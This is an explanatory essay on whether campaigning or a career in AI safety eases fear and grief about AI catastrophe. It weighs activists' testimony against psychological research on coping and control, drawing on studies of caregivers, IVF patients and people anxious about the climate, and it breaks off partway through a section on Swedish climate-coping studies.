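# Activism and career change as ways of coping with distress about AI risk

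## The claim that taking action relieves despair about AI

People who believe that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, can find the belief hard to live with. Some of them recommend action as a remedy, either joining a campaign or changing career to work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm. They claim that a person who acts will feel better than one who only worries.

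A longtime volunteer with PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, tells every new volunteer that "action is the antidote to anxiety." The volunteer's reasoning is that acting on a worry gives people a sense of agency over the problem, which tends to reduce their anxiety. The volunteer thinks hope works in much the same way, and tells people to create it themselves instead of waiting to be rescued.

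The rest of the volunteer's advice is more cautious. The volunteer says the usual mental health tools for anxiety and grief still work, because nobody can emotionally take in something as large as the end of the world. The volunteer also advises anyone in an acute crisis, or whose activism has become unsustainable, to put getting well first, since others will carry on the work in the meantime. Not everyone responds the same way.

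The volunteer's own history doesn't fit the slogan neatly. For about a year from March 2023, they grew more anxious about extinction even as they gave money to organisations working on AI risk, helped with projects that bring newcomers into AI safety, and volunteered for PauseAI online. One evening they broke down sobbing, convinced that the world was going to end and that they were not doing enough to stop it. They resolved to do whatever seemed most useful, however unpleasant, then founded a local group in a state that had none and went out with flyers, expecting mockery. Almost everyone was nice, and the volunteer even had fun. They went on to meet state and federal legislators, one of whom introduced a bill on AI safety transparency.

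The volunteer now reports being anxious when taking action and depressed when not. The anxiety used to be about the end of the world and is now about talking to people and preparing presentations, although the volunteer still thinks it more likely than not that everyone will die soon.

The volunteer's anxiety rose despite a year of donating and volunteering, and what relief they got came after a bigger and more frightening commitment. They explain this by saying they had been holding back, which may well be right. But the same explanation could be given for anyone who acts and stays anxious, so no counterexample could count against the claim that action relieves despair. Believing that they haven't done enough is also bad for people whose distress is already mostly guilt.

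### The distress, and how many people share the worry

AI risk distress is fear, grief, guilt or hopelessness about severe harm from AI, up to human extinction. It does not include worry about losing one's job to a machine. Duleba's *For every ailment under the sun*, a speech for secular solstice gatherings, describes how hard it is to face the possible end of humanity "without crumpling", and how easy it is to panic or look away.

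Distress about AI risk differs a good deal from person to person. In *Psychology of AI doomers and AI optimists*, Joep Meindertsma, the founder of PauseAI, discusses it with Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist with several clients in the AI safety community. Some of Ivanov's clients fear for their children. Others fear dying young, or fear that they and everyone they love will suffer forever. Ivanov also describes a spiral in which a client considers the work so important that anxiety stops them from doing it, which makes the anxiety worse. Meindertsma had thought about AI safety for years without feeling scared. Then he saw GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, and began to picture how things could go wrong in his own life. He cried every few days for perhaps two months, and compares the experience to grief after the diagnosis of a fatal disease.

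Milder worry is very common. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, November 2026). AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reports that 64% of US adults held that view, while 8% thought development was too slow. Neither figure measures distress, since people can tell a pollster they are concerned but rarely think about the issue.

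### What campaigns and training programs promise

The volunteer is describing one person's experience. Most organisations that recruit people into the field are more cautious about saying that action relieves despair, and some make no claim about feelings.

The closest match to the slogan comes from 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address large global problems. On its podcast in the summer of 2026, host Luisa Rodriguez and Spencer Greenberg, founder of the psychology website ClearerThinking.org, discussed his team's survey of about 80 people working on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and other causes. Rodriguez described a "striking pattern" among those who struggled with hopelessness: their anxiety went down once they started working on the problem, and even a small task was easier to bear than passive dread. A couple of respondents objected that the survey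 gave them no way to say that the work had improved their mental health. They wrote that hopelessness had been one of their biggest problems and that the work had resolved it.

The written version of the claim is weaker. Rodriguez (2026) writes in *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* that respondents "sometimes reported" that beginning concrete work reduced their anxiety, but she gives no count. The objection from those two or so respondents helps explain why. As Rodriguez recalled it, the question asked how difficult the work had been for people's mental health, with answers from zero to a lot, so anyone whose mental health had improved had to say so in a comment. Relief may therefore be more common than the comments suggest, but the survey cannot show how common. The published results also do not separate people who work on AI from people who work on factory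 farming.

The same respondents had all taken the kind of action in question, yet the median respondent reported six psychological difficulties; 54% reported anxiety or worry, and 29% hopelessness or depression. Few seemed to have a clinical disorder, and Rodriguez describes the typical problem as chronic strain in people who still function. These figures show that action is not literally an "antidote", but without a measurement from before the respondents took up the work, nobody can say whether their distress had lessened.

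Greenberg backed the claim with a clinical argument. He thinks depression sets in when a person sees nothing of value left to do, and he compared it to being stuck in a collapsed cave with enough food and water to survive but no reason to get up. Depressed people then drop activities they used to value, feel worse, and drop more of them. Behavioural activation, an established treatment for depression, targets this loop. Patients list activities they normally enjoy, predict how much they will enjoy each one, do it anyway, and then rate how it went. It usually goes better than they predicted. Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that this fits the advice to find a problem and work on it, even for someone who thinks nothing matters.

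The success of behavioural activation, a treatment for low mood, partly supports the claim that taking action relieves despair about AI. It is a reason to expect that a withdrawn, hopeless person will benefit from doing things. But seeing friends or going for a walk would serve the treatment's purpose as well as lobbying would, so its success gives much less reason to think that the activities should concern AI, or that doing them will make the thought of extinction less frightening.

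BlueDot Impact runs free courses that lead people into AI safety work, but it does not advertise *AGI Strategy* or *The Future of AI* as a way to feel less concerned about AI. *AGI Strategy* is a 25-hour course on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. BlueDot aims it at readers who doubt that the companies building such systems have a serious plan, and offers them help launching a career, a clearer way to think about the future and a network of people who can help them find opportunities. The pitch for *The Future of AI*, a two-hour introduction, includes the line "Turn individual concern into collective understanding and action."

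PauseAI's official recruiting is closer to BlueDot's than to the volunteer's. Its *Take action* appeals to results: "Your actions matter more than you think." Its *The difficult psychology of existential risk* lists many reasons why people fail to believe in the danger or act on it, then closes by offering hope and "very rewarding work". Rewarding work is a smaller promise than relief from anxiety. The page also includes a first-person admission of feeling stressed and anxious while writing it, partly from fear of the end of the world and partly from the pressure to do something about it, and adds that such stress can motivate people or paralyse them.

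### How coping works

Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman's *Stress, Appraisal, and Coping* (1984) sets out a standard psychological framework for questions like this one. In this framework, whether an event causes stress depends on two judgments. In primary appraisal, a person judges whether the event threatens anything they care about. In secondary appraisal, they judge what they can do about it and whether that would work. Stress arises when the demands of the situation seem to exceed the person's resources. Coping is whatever they then think or do to manage those demands, whether or not it succeeds. The results change how they see the situation, and they appraise it again.

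Meindertsma gives a fair description of secondary appraisal in Meindertsma and Ivanov, though he doesn't use the term. He says that people who hear about AI risk quickly notice that they are not lobbyists, politicians or safety researchers, and conclude that they can do nothing. He suspects that this powerlessness is one reason the idea is so hard to take in. Someone who thinks that a pause is possible, and that they might help bring it about, finds it easier to take the danger in. In terms of the theory, the threat is as large as before, but the person thinks they have more options.

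Lazarus and Folkman distinguished two kinds of coping, and Folkman later added another.

Problem-focused coping means trying to change the cause of distress, for example by writing to a legislator to ask for limits on AI development. How much it helps depends partly on perceived control, the extent to which a person believes their actions affect the result.

Emotion-focused coping tries to relieve the feeling directly, for example through distraction, distance or comfort from others. Meindertsma does this too. He runs a campaign to get people to stop ignoring the risks of AI, but he says that he occasionally needs to stick his own head in the sand to function.

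Meaning-focused coping means drawing on values, purpose and grounded hope to keep going while a problem persists. Folkman developed the idea in the 1990s after studying people who cared for partners with AIDS, many of whom reported moments of happiness amid severe distress. Maria Ojala later applied it to young people's worry about climate change. *Another Way to Be Okay* gives an example from the AI community. Its author helps people with relationship and sex problems, which does not address AI risk, and finds meaning in making the world a little more worth saving for whatever time is left.

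A protester outside an AI company's office is trying to change the company's behaviour, standing among people who share the fear, and living up to their own values. If they go home calmer, any of the three could be the cause. One person who attended a PauseAI conference wrote that returning to the subject after a few years of avoiding it had brought the anxiety back more viscerally than before. Talking with others in person, including people at the conference who faced the issue calmly, helped them most against despair, so a support group might have helped as much.

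### Four claims in one slogan

"Action is the antidote to anxiety" could mean at least four things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

1. Acting lowers threat-specific distress, meaning distress about the danger itself. To test this, a researcher has to ask about fear or grief over AI and keep the answers separate from general mood.
2. Acting lowers general anxiety or depression. The relevant measures are ordinary clinical questionnaires about restlessness, sleep, low mood and the like, with no mention of AI.
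3. Acting raises wellbeing without lowering distress. The person gains friends, purpose or enjoyment and stays as frightened as they were.
4. Acting replaces one worry with another.

The volunteer's account supports some of these and counts against others. The volunteer is no longer anxious about the end of the world, which fits a fall in threat-specific distress, but still feels anxious when acting and depressed after stopping. Fear of presentations has also replaced fear of extinction. That may be an improvement, since a presentation is soon over and a speaker can rehearse for it. But the volunteer did not become a calmer person, as a newcomer who hears the slogan might hope to.

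Ivanov finds AI safety work a lot of fun and would not change it for any other job, but he describes himself as a somewhat anxious person and thinks his anxiety adds to his urge to act. When poor health kept him from working for a couple of months, he noticed that he was thinking much less about AI risk and could imagine an okay life with only occasional anxiety (Meindertsma and Ivanov). He still chose to return to the work. It seems to have increased his enjoyment, and it may also have kept him worried. Meindertsma, by contrast, finds campaigning far less fun than his regular job of writing software, and he mostly feels an enormous responsibility.

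*Burnout, depression, and AI safety*, an advice essay for people in the field, offers a rough test for distinguishing distress about AI from general depression, which is to ask whether one feels hopeless about other things too. Someone who feels hopeless about most plans probably has depression, with hopelessness about AI as one symptom. If the hopelessness is confined to AI safety, it is more likely to be the cause of the low mood, and the essay warns that exercise, meditation or medication will probably not fix it. Time off will not either, and people return from a few months' leave with the same problem. Advice to campaign could therefore suit someone whose hopelessness is confined to AI safety but fail to address another person's depression.

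### Why testimony cannot settle the matter

Nearly everyone quoted so far on the benefits of action was still active when they spoke. The volunteer has stayed with PauseAI for years, and Greenberg's team surveyed people working in their fields. These two sources leave out people who tried activism, felt worse and quit.

Interviewing only the people who stay in a campaign can make activism seem more helpful than it is. Suppose that 100 frightened people join a campaign, and that it makes 30 of them feel better, makes 30 feel worse and leaves 40 unchanged. Suppose also that 24 of the people it helped, 20 of the unchanged and 6 of those it made feel worse are still members two years later. If a visitor interviews all 50 and everyone answers honestly, 48% will say that activism helped them and 12% that it hurt them, even though it helped and hurt equal numbers of the original 100.

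Nobody knows the real departure rates, but Rodriguez reports that 45% of Greenberg's respondents had considered cutting back or leaving. Looking only at current members could also understate how much action helps, because a person who joined a campaign in a panic, calmed down and returned to ordinary life would be missing from the membership too.

The timing of commitments, as well as departures, makes the claim hard to assess. People often make a big commitment when they feel at their worst, as the volunteer did on the evening of the breakdown, and they will probably feel somewhat better in six months whatever they do. Fear also fades with familiarity. One person in an online discussion recalled that after about 18 months the likely end of humanity stopped feeling raw and became an ordinary fact about the world, and didn't attribute the change to activism. The volunteer also mentions having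 done a lot of "processing".

Meindertsma thinks that taking action requires a really optimistic type of person who believes that their influence matters and that there is a way out. If he is right, activists would tend to be more hopeful than other worried people even if activism didn't make them more hopeful.

To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to measure people's distress about AI and general mood before they join, follow those who quit and those who stay, and compare both groups with equally frightened people who never joined.

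## Acting on the problem when one person controls little of it

Without such a study, the best guide is research on when acting on a problem helps in general. Most of it is about people with other troubles, including illness, infertility and university life, and a smaller part is about people worried about the climate.

### How acting could help

Problem-focused coping most obviously relieves distress by removing the threat. A tenant with a leaking roof calls a roofer, and when the leak stops, so does the worry. People frightened of AI can't count on this, because one person can't remove the danger. Even if a campaign did prevent a catastrophe, its members might never find out, since the outcome would look the same if no catastrophe had been coming.

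Acting could also raise perceived control while the threat remains. *Physical function and quality of well-being in fibromyalgia*, a study of people with a chronic pain condition, applies "perceived control" to a person's behaviour and internal states as well as to outcomes. A person may be sure they can control their own behaviour but have no hope of affecting the outcome they fear.

Rewarding activity could also help, as it does in behavioural activation, the treatment for depression that Greenberg described. This benefit doesn't depend on having control over AI. The PauseAI volunteer's enjoyable first outing with flyers would probably have lifted their mood even if everyone had thrown the flyers away. By the same reasoning, a campaigner who spends months alone on a dull reply to a government consultation may feel no better, even if the reply greatly improves the final rules.

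### Matching the response to the amount of control

Folkman, Lazarus and Schaefer's goodness-of-fit hypothesis is that people adjust better when their way of coping suits the amount of control they think they have. It predicts that someone whose landlord has overcharged them will do best by disputing the bill, while someone whose parent has died will do better by attending to their grief, since they can't change what happened. Applied to AI, it predicts that campaigning will frustrate a person who believes that nothing they do affects the outcome.

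The hypothesis concerns perceived control, so two campaigners with the same influence could feel quite different. An exaggerated belief in one's influence should be as comforting as an accurate one until events disprove it. PauseAI tells readers that their actions matter more than they think, and this message may comfort them whether or not it is true.

To test the hypothesis, a researcher has to do more than check whether people who tackle their problems feel better. Let D be depressed mood, P the amount of problem-focused coping and C perceived control:

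D = a + bP + cC + d(P × C)

Each extra unit of problem-focused coping changes depressed mood by b + dC, where C is control over the problem. If the hypothesis is right, d is negative, so acting on a problem lowers depressed mood more as control rises. On a stronger version, b + dC becomes positive when control is low enough, so acting on an uncontrollable problem makes people feel worse. For emotion-focused coping, the hypothesis implies that d is positive.

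Park, Folkman and Bostrom (2001), in *Appraisals of controllability and coping in caregivers and HIV+ men*, tested the hypothesis on 305 gay men. Of these, 82 were caregivers with HIV, 162 were caregivers without HIV, and 61 had HIV but were not caregivers. The researchers assessed each man several times over two years, so they could compare his responses over time as well as with those of the other men. They found support for the hypothesis in problem-focused coping, less in emotion-focused coping, and none in meaning-focused coping.

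A man's depressed mood changed along with how well his coping fitted his sense of control. But men whose coping generally fitted well were no less depressed than men whose coping generally fitted badly. Park and colleagues concluded that fit describes how a person deals with a particular situation, and is not a personality trait or "coping style". If that carries over to AI, it would be a mistake to sort newcomers by whether activism suits them. The same person might benefit from lobbying while a bill is open to amendment, and need something else in the week after it fails.

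Diary studies of students have given conflicting results. Park and other colleagues asked 190 undergraduates to report their most stressful event each day for 28 days, how much they could control it, how they coped and how they felt. Problem-focused coping went with good mood more strongly when the students had more control, as the hypothesis predicts. Leslie-Miller, Joormann and Quinn (2024), in *Coping Flexibility*, analysed 409 daily diaries from 75 students and found no such pattern for problem-focused coping, but they did find that control mattered for emotion-focused coping. Relying on it more than usual went with less depressed mood on days when an event was unusually stressful and hard to control, but with more depressed mood on stressful days when students felt very much in control. Acceptance and looking for a positive side seemed to account for most of this pattern.

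The best evidence that acting can make matters worse comes from research on infertility treatment. Terry and Hynes (1998), in *Adjustment to a Low-Control Situation*, followed Australian women through a failed attempt at in vitro fertilisation (IVF). The women answered questions before treatment; 171 answered again within two weeks of hearing the result, and 139 about six weeks later. Before treatment, they rated their control over the outcome on a scale from 1 (none) to 6 (total), and the median rating was 1.

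Terry and Hynes suspected that earlier studies had combined coping responses with opposite effects, so they measured narrower categories. Women who tried to manage the problem, for example by learning more about their infertility, were more distressed, mainly in the first two weeks. Women who tried to step back and accept the situation adjusted better. Escapism, such as hoping for a miracle, was associated with worse adjustment throughout. Women who talked about their feelings or otherwise expressed them reported adjusting better, although their partners later tended to rate them as coping worse.

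These results held after Terry and Hynes allowed for each woman's distress before treatment. But a woman who takes the news especially hard may look for solutions because she is distressed, so the coping may not have caused the distress. A failed attempt also can't be reversed, while the danger from AI lies ahead, so a campaigner is more like a woman deciding whether to try again than one who has just had bad news. Terry and Hynes suggest that planning may be quite appropriate several weeks after the failed attempt.

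The earlier studies that Terry and Hynes reviewed had mixed results. Patients with arthritis or cancer did better if they looked for information, even though they saw little chance of controlling their illness. In another study, people facing uncontrollable events had more symptoms if they used problem-focused coping. In three further samples, problem-focused coping had no reliable relation to depression when people thought the situation could not change. These results are some evidence that acting on a problem helps less when people have little control over it, but rather weak evidence that it does harm.

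### What happens with worry about the climate

Climate change is a closer comparison to AI risk than a failed IVF attempt is, because it threatens everyone and no individual can stop it. Zaremba, Kulesza and colleagues (2022), in *A wise person plants a tree a day before the end*, note in their review of earlier work that acting alone can increase distress, because individuals lack the power to remove the threat. They think acting together may reduce that distress. Ágoston, Csaba and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Types of Eco-Anxiety, Eco-Guilt, Eco-Grief, and Eco-Coping*, warn against relying only on problem-focused coping when a stressor is hard to control. Both groups took these claims from earlier literature, and the interviews they then carried out can't show whether the claims are true.

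In a survey of 323 young Australians, *Estimating the impacts of climate distress amongst an Australian youth population*, problem-focused coping had no significant relation to distress about the climate, whether or not the researchers adjusted for other characteristics. After adjustment, each extra point on the coping scale was compatible with anything from 0.3 points less distress to 4.2 points more, on a distress scale that runs to 36. This range allows for harm but for very little benefit. Of the respondents, 71.5% did not believe that their actions made a difference to climate change.

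More altruistic respondents were more distressed, which surprised the researchers because altruism is usually associated with wellbeing. They suggest that caring about others may hurt more when a person feels unable to help. People who take up AI safety out of concern for humanity could easily feel that way.

The null result for problem-focused coping is weaker evidence than it looks. The survey began during pandemic restrictions and soon after Australia's worst wildfire season, when many kinds of action were difficult. It also measured coping as a general style, so a student who tackled coursework energetically could have scored high without doing anything about the climate.

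### One letter among a thousand

Suppose that 1,000 people each send one letter supporting an AI safety law, and that all the letters count equally. Together they raise the chance that the law passes from 10% to 12%. On average, each letter adds 0.002 percentage points, or 1 chance in 50,000. There may be a threshold, such as a legislator who changes her mind once 600 letters have arrived, but no sender can know whether their own letter will make the difference.

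Yet each of the 1,000 letter-writers has complete control over whether their own letter goes out. As *Outcome expectancies moderate the association between worry about climate change* explains, the psychologist Albert Bandura distinguished personal efficacy, the belief that one can perform an action, from outcome expectancy, the belief that the action will bring about a result. A letter-writer can have high personal efficacy and almost no outcome expectancy.

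Two of the contributors, Ana and Ben, might send identical letters but focus on different things. Ana focuses on the letter, which she can plan, write, post and finish. Under the theory, she is acting on a controllable problem and is predicted to feel better. Ben focuses on the vote. If he sends another 49 letters, and all of them count as much as the first, he will have added a tenth of a percentage point to the law's chance of passing. Even with the whole campaign, the law has an 88% chance of failing. The theory predicts that writing letters will frustrate him, and that acceptance or company would help him more.

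But Ana's original fear was that AI would kill people, and she has even less control over that than over the law. If the law would cut the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, her letter cuts it by about one in five million. She does control whether she has done her part, but that has more to do with guilt than with fear. Posting a letter seems unlikely to make extinction less frightening, but it could well stop her feeling that she is standing by.

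Even the guilt will ease only if she accepts a limit on how much she is obliged to do. One respondent to Greenberg's survey, whose comment was read out on the 80,000 Hours podcast, wrote that because the world's needs are practically unlimited, "no amount of work registers as enough". Someone who holds that standard can send fifty letters and feel no better than Ben.

Ben still has a good reason to write the letter, even though he has almost no control over the result. If the law would save a million lives, one letter saves 20 on average. The goodness-of-fit hypothesis is about how acting will feel, so people can't use it to decide whether they ought to act.

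### Borrowing control from a group

Ben might feel better if he thought about the campaign's influence instead of his own, since the campaign shifts the odds a thousand times as much as he does. In group-based control theory, according to *To change, but not to preserve!*, people whose sense of personal control is threatened turn to groups they belong to and try to regain control as a "we" instead of an "I". The group has to look capable, and *The Control Motivation Function of Populist Attitudes* describes a suitable group as one that pursues shared goals and has a good chance of affecting its environment. Its members can come to see themselves as capable too.

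*Striving for group agency* reports evidence for part of this. After a threat to their personal control, participants identified more strongly with capable groups they belonged to, and this identification increased their sense of collective control. They also felt more supported by other members. The research did not concern AI, and feeling more in control is not the same as feeling less afraid of a particular danger. The support might also be what helps, rather than the sense of control, since a frightened person could take comfort from fellow campaigners while expecting the campaign to fail.

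The group also does not have to work on the problem that caused the distress. The paper on populist attitudes mentions that an ethnic group can restore a feeling of control, and people can also restore it by succeeding in another part of their lives. Someone frightened of AI might therefore get the same benefit from belonging to a thriving neighbourhood association or from sorting out their finances.

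*Media Exposure to Climate Change, Anxiety, and Efficacy Beliefs* suggests that belief in a group's power may lower anxiety about climate change by restoring people's confidence that they can deal with the problem together. This is plausible, but a small campaign that shifts the odds by 2 percentage points still has little control over the outcome. Members who feel better because they expect to win are likely to be disappointed, and repeated defeats could make the group seem no more capable than its members are alone.

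The belief that one's own contribution makes a difference to a collective effort is more modest and might last longer. *Believing in "making a difference" to collective efforts* calls this belief participative efficacy and uses it to explain why people join campaigns. Someone who is confident that the group will succeed has little selfish reason to take part, since they expect to gain little from their own participation, yet people with more confidence in the group are more likely to join. Ana can reasonably believe that her letter strengthens the campaign, and this stays true even if the law fails. The research explains why people take part, but showing that participative efficacy makes them less distressed would take a separate study.

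In *Believing That We Can Change Our World for the Better*, Hamann, Wullenkord and colleagues sort these beliefs by agent (who acts), action (what they do) and aim (what they hope to achieve). "I can write a letter", "my letter helps the campaign" and "we can get the law passed" differ on at least one of these points. A survey that asked AI activists only whether they felt able to make a difference would not distinguish between them.

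### Relief without effect, and effect without relief

The same activity can count as problem-focused or emotion-focused coping, depending on why a person does it. Zaremba and colleagues interviewed 40 Poles who were strongly concerned about the climate. They classified collective climate action as problem-focused when people acted because they held others, such as polluting companies, responsible for the damage, and as emotion-focused when people saw the climate as a lost cause.

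Greenberg gave 80,000 Hours an example of an activity that feels like dealing with a danger but maintains the fear. A friend of his is terrified of flying even though he flies regularly, and people generally lose their fear of things they face repeatedly. Before each trip the friend constantly checks the weather, and he cancels or travels another way unless the forecast is perfect. Greenberg thinks the friend stays afraid because he has learned only that flying is safe for people who check the weather obsessively and avoid flying on less than perfect days.

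Greenberg sees the same habit in people who follow every piece of AI news. He guesses that at least 97% of the time, an alarming article only reminds them of something they already knew or expected, though they may think they are bravely facing the danger by reading it. He recommends choosing a few trusted sources and ignoring the rest. Rodriguez objected that flying really is safe, whereas the dangers from AI are not under control. Someone who believes in those dangers won't learn anything comforting by putting the phone away. But she added that reading every update doesn't make them safer either.

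Campaigning could become the same kind of habit if a person came to believe they could bear the danger only while campaigning. They would then need to campaign more and more, and any break would bring the fear back. The PauseAI volunteer's report of being depressed when not taking action is consistent with this, although people also feel low for simpler reasons when they stop doing something they care about.

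An action can bring relief without being useful, or the reverse. Someone who signs an online petition may feel calmer for the evening, and perhaps less inclined to do anything else, even if the company it targets has already decided to ignore it. A volunteer, on the other hand, might spend three months reading a draft safety standard, find a loophole and write to the official in charge, who closes it but never replies. The volunteer has helped, but has worked alone, received no thanks and spent the time learning in detail how things could go wrong.

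Someone unsure which kind of activity they are doing could ask whether they would continue if they learned that it had no effect on AI. If they would, they are probably doing it for comfort. That is a good reason, and according to the goodness-of-fit hypothesis, emotion-focused coping suits situations where control is low. But it would be a mistake to count the activity as a contribution to safety and leave the useful work undone. Some of the 17 Hungarians whom Ágoston and colleagues interviewed had a similar complaint about climate guilt. They thought it pushes people into acts that don't necessarily help, when they should be putting more pressure on companies.

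### Choosing the task that soothes

Desperation could distort people's choice of work as well as their feelings about it. People disagree about what would make advanced AI safe, and often about whether a given project is a step in the right direction. Living with both terror and that much uncertainty is hard, so a person in that state has a strong motive to believe that some plan will work and to prefer tasks with visible results. They might organise a rally because it will bring 200 people to a square by Saturday, even though ten private meetings with a legislator's staff would have done more. Researchers can make the same mistake by working on whatever yields a measurable result.

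This argument is about motives, so visible work may still be useful. The rally may well be the better choice, since legislators notice crowds, but the danger is that a frightened organiser would choose it even if it weren't.

Valentine, who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an organisation that ran workshops on clear thinking, makes a broader criticism in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, an essay from mid-2025. In Valentine's view, the community around LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, has followed one strategy for about two decades, which is to frighten people into donating, frightening others or going into research. Valentine argues that alarm makes sense if a house is on fire, but if the house is sinking into quicksand over decades, its occupants can't stay alarmed for that long and end up exhausted as well as trapped. Valentine also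 says that feeling compelled to act when one's actions seem to have no effect is a formula for burnout, which is close to what the goodness-of-fit hypothesis predicts.

Valentine also suggests that some people may carry pain from infancy that affects how they see the whole world, and may express it by talking about doom. On this account, they feel heard but not comforted when others agree that everything is terrible, so they have to make the doom sound worse. Valentine has some first-hand experience of this, having come to believe in 2020 that the fear of the world's end had been working "like an addictive drug".

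This is speculation as an account of a whole community. Valentine is unsure whether it is happening at all, and grants that it would be hard for anyone to prove that it isn't. Valentine also accepts that it has no bearing on how dangerous AI is, because a person can project an old fear and still be right about a new threat. The evidence about results is more telling. Valentine thinks CFAR's main contribution was arguably its role in inspiring Elon Musk to create OpenAI. If so, people who were trying hard to prevent a disaster may have brought it closer.

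The essay proposes that people seriously reconsider the focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels basically the same as it did in 2025. The first commenter objected to the date, saying that most people they knew with fairly short forecasts thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so they would learn little from an uneventful 2028. This is a good objection to the deadline, but it doesn't address the concern about exhaustion, because people will have to keep going for longer if the crucial years are further off.

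The risk of burnout is the best reason not to dismiss relief from distress as a distraction. Greenberg described a distinction between "dirty fuel" and "clean fuel" that he took from Stephen Zerfas, a guest on his podcast. Dirty fuel means driving oneself with harsh self-criticism, which often works but does serious psychological harm and may end in burnout. Clean fuel means motives that don't do that harm, such as interest in the work or the pleasure of doing it with others. Greenberg advises people to try such motives on small tasks first, because those who have always relied on guilt are often afraid to give it up.

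Suppose one task does 10 units of good a month but is so grim that the person quits after three months, while a pleasanter task does 4 units a month and the person keeps it up for two years. The grim task yields 30 units in total and the pleasanter one 96, so it would be sensible to choose the work that makes them feel better. This argument fails if the pleasanter task does no good, as when someone spends two years signing petitions that everyone ignores.

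People may not need to get comfort and results from the same activity. Greenberg notes that people trying to improve how they spend their free time often replace something restful with something productive, which leaves their need for rest unmet. He suggests looking for another activity that meets the same need, such as a walk or a call with a friend. Someone who signs petitions mainly to calm down could likewise find another way to calm down, and choose their campaign work for its effect.

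## Finding meaning in the effort whatever the outcome

Park and colleagues tested the goodness-of-fit hypothesis and found no sign that meaning-focused coping depends on how much control a person has. That makes it an obvious candidate for people frightened of AI, who have little control and may stay frightened for years.

### Folkman's caregivers

*Positive psychological states and coping with severe stress* (Folkman, 1997) reports on a long-term study of men caring for partners with AIDS. According to a book chapter by Folkman and others (1997), the partners were dying at an age when most people are building relationships, and nobody could do much to hold back the disease. Some of the caregivers also had HIV, so they were watching an illness they might later develop. Nearly all the caregivers stayed committed to their partners and cared for them until the end, according to UCSF's *Stress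 and Coping in Gay Male Caregivers of Men with AIDS*.

Along with intense distress, the men reported positive states of mind while caring for their partners and after their partners died. *From Vulnerability to Growth* (2000) cites similar findings about bereavement and disability, where positive emotions were as common as negative ones.

Lazarus and Folkman's two-part scheme didn't explain this well. The caregivers could neither fix the problem nor calm their distress for long, because the illness got worse whatever they did and each new symptom brought the distress back. The scheme also treated emotion mainly as something unpleasant to reduce, so it offered no account of where the good moments came from or whether they had any effect.

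In Folkman's revision, finding something good in a problem that won't go away produces positive emotion, which restores some of the energy people need for the next problem. *The stress can be unbearable*, a paper about caregivers, summarises her results, reporting that men who found positive aspects of their situation had more positive states of mind, which helped them keep up the effort of coping.

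*Blessings or burdens*, a study of family caregivers in Asia, lists five things that people do when they cope by finding meaning. They find benefits in the situation, remind themselves of those benefits, set goals that give them a sense of competence, reorder their priorities, and give ordinary events a positive meaning. A man who has given up on a cure for his partner might decide to get her to a sister's wedding, let his career suffer without much regret, and treasure a good breakfast together. Similarly, a campaigner who despairs of stopping AI development could set out to meet one legislator this month.

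Finding meaning in the effort doesn't make it less demanding. Dieker and Qualls (2022), in *Meaning Focused Coping*, surveyed 219 people caring for a parent or spouse with dementia. Those who used more meaning-focused coping felt less trapped in the role, more competent and more aware of having grown, but they felt about as overloaded as the other caregivers.

### Denial, optimism, acceptance and distraction

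To an observer, finding meaning in the effort looks similar to several other ways of feeling better about a danger. For example, Maya, a hypothetical volunteer, thinks there is a 20% chance that powerful AI systems will lead to catastrophe. She spends six months urging a company to delay a new one, but the company releases it.

If Maya now decides, without learning anything new about the danger, that it was exaggerated all along, she is in denial. *Understanding the Spectrum of Anxiety Responses to Climate Change* (Soutar and Wand, 2022) reviews a study in which a Norwegian student did much the same with global warming, saying it was not "as bad as they want to describe it". If a good argument had lowered Maya's 20% estimate, she would just have changed her mind.

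Wishful optimism accepts that the danger is real but assumes that something will avert it. Maya, for example, tells herself that somebody clever will surely fix the problem in time, though she has no idea who or how. Her comfort depends on that forecast, so next month's news could take it away. Not all hope is like this, and psychologists who study worry about the climate distinguish constructive hope from hope based on denial. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2024) note in *Intergenerational concern relates to constructive coping and emotional reactions to climate change* that people who are keen to leave a good legacy tend to have more constructive hope and less hope based on denial.

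Plain acceptance means that Maya stops fighting the fact that the system is out. This may calm her, but she could then either return to work or give up. It is hard to tell these two responses apart with a questionnaire. *Correlates of climate change distress* found no link between acceptance and distress about the climate, and suggests that an item such as "I think that I must learn to live with it" may partly measure resignation.

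Distraction only moves Maya's attention. She watches a film and feels better for two hours, but nothing has changed when it ends. Distraction can still be sensible. One climate activist in Soutar and Wand's review had come out of a crisis partly by keeping climate change in the background, and said, "I barely think about climate change now."

Maya is using meaning-focused coping if she still puts the risk at 20%, isn't counting on a rescue, can think about the release, and finds something in those six months that she wouldn't want to have missed. Perhaps she did what she believes a decent person would do, with people she admires. She may still be miserable that evening. Malboeuf-Hurtubise, Léger-Goodes and colleagues (2024), in *Meaning making and fostering radical hope*, point out that distress and a sense of meaning can arise together, and that some people value the pain of climate anxiety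 because it shows they care.

### Ojala's Swedish studies

Ojala saw a similarity between caring for a dying partner and worrying about the climate, because one person can't solve either problem but both call for continued effort. Her early studies were qualitative. One of them, *Regulating worry, promoting hope* (2012), covered 90 children, 146 adolescents and a group of young adults. The review *Eco-anxiety in children* (Léger-Goodes, Malboeuf-Hurtubise and colleagues, 2022) lists the first two samples. Some young people in these studies described their worry and then looked at the problem differently, for example by recalling that public awareness had grown in recent years. Others said they trusted scientists or environmental organisations. Still others said that the threat was exaggerated or that they couldn't be bothered to care.

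Ojala (2012), in *How do children cope with global climate change*, turned these answers into a questionnaire and gave it to 293 Swedish 12-year-olds in late 2009. It has three scales:

- Problem-focused coping: "I think about what I myself can do", searching for information about what a child can do, and talking with family and friends about how to help.
- Meaning-focused coping: six items, including "I have faith in humanity; we can fix all problems", "I trust the politicians" and "Even though it is a big problem, one has to have hope".
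- Playing down the threat, which was the only emotion-focused coping she measured: for example, "Nothing serious will happen during my lifetime".

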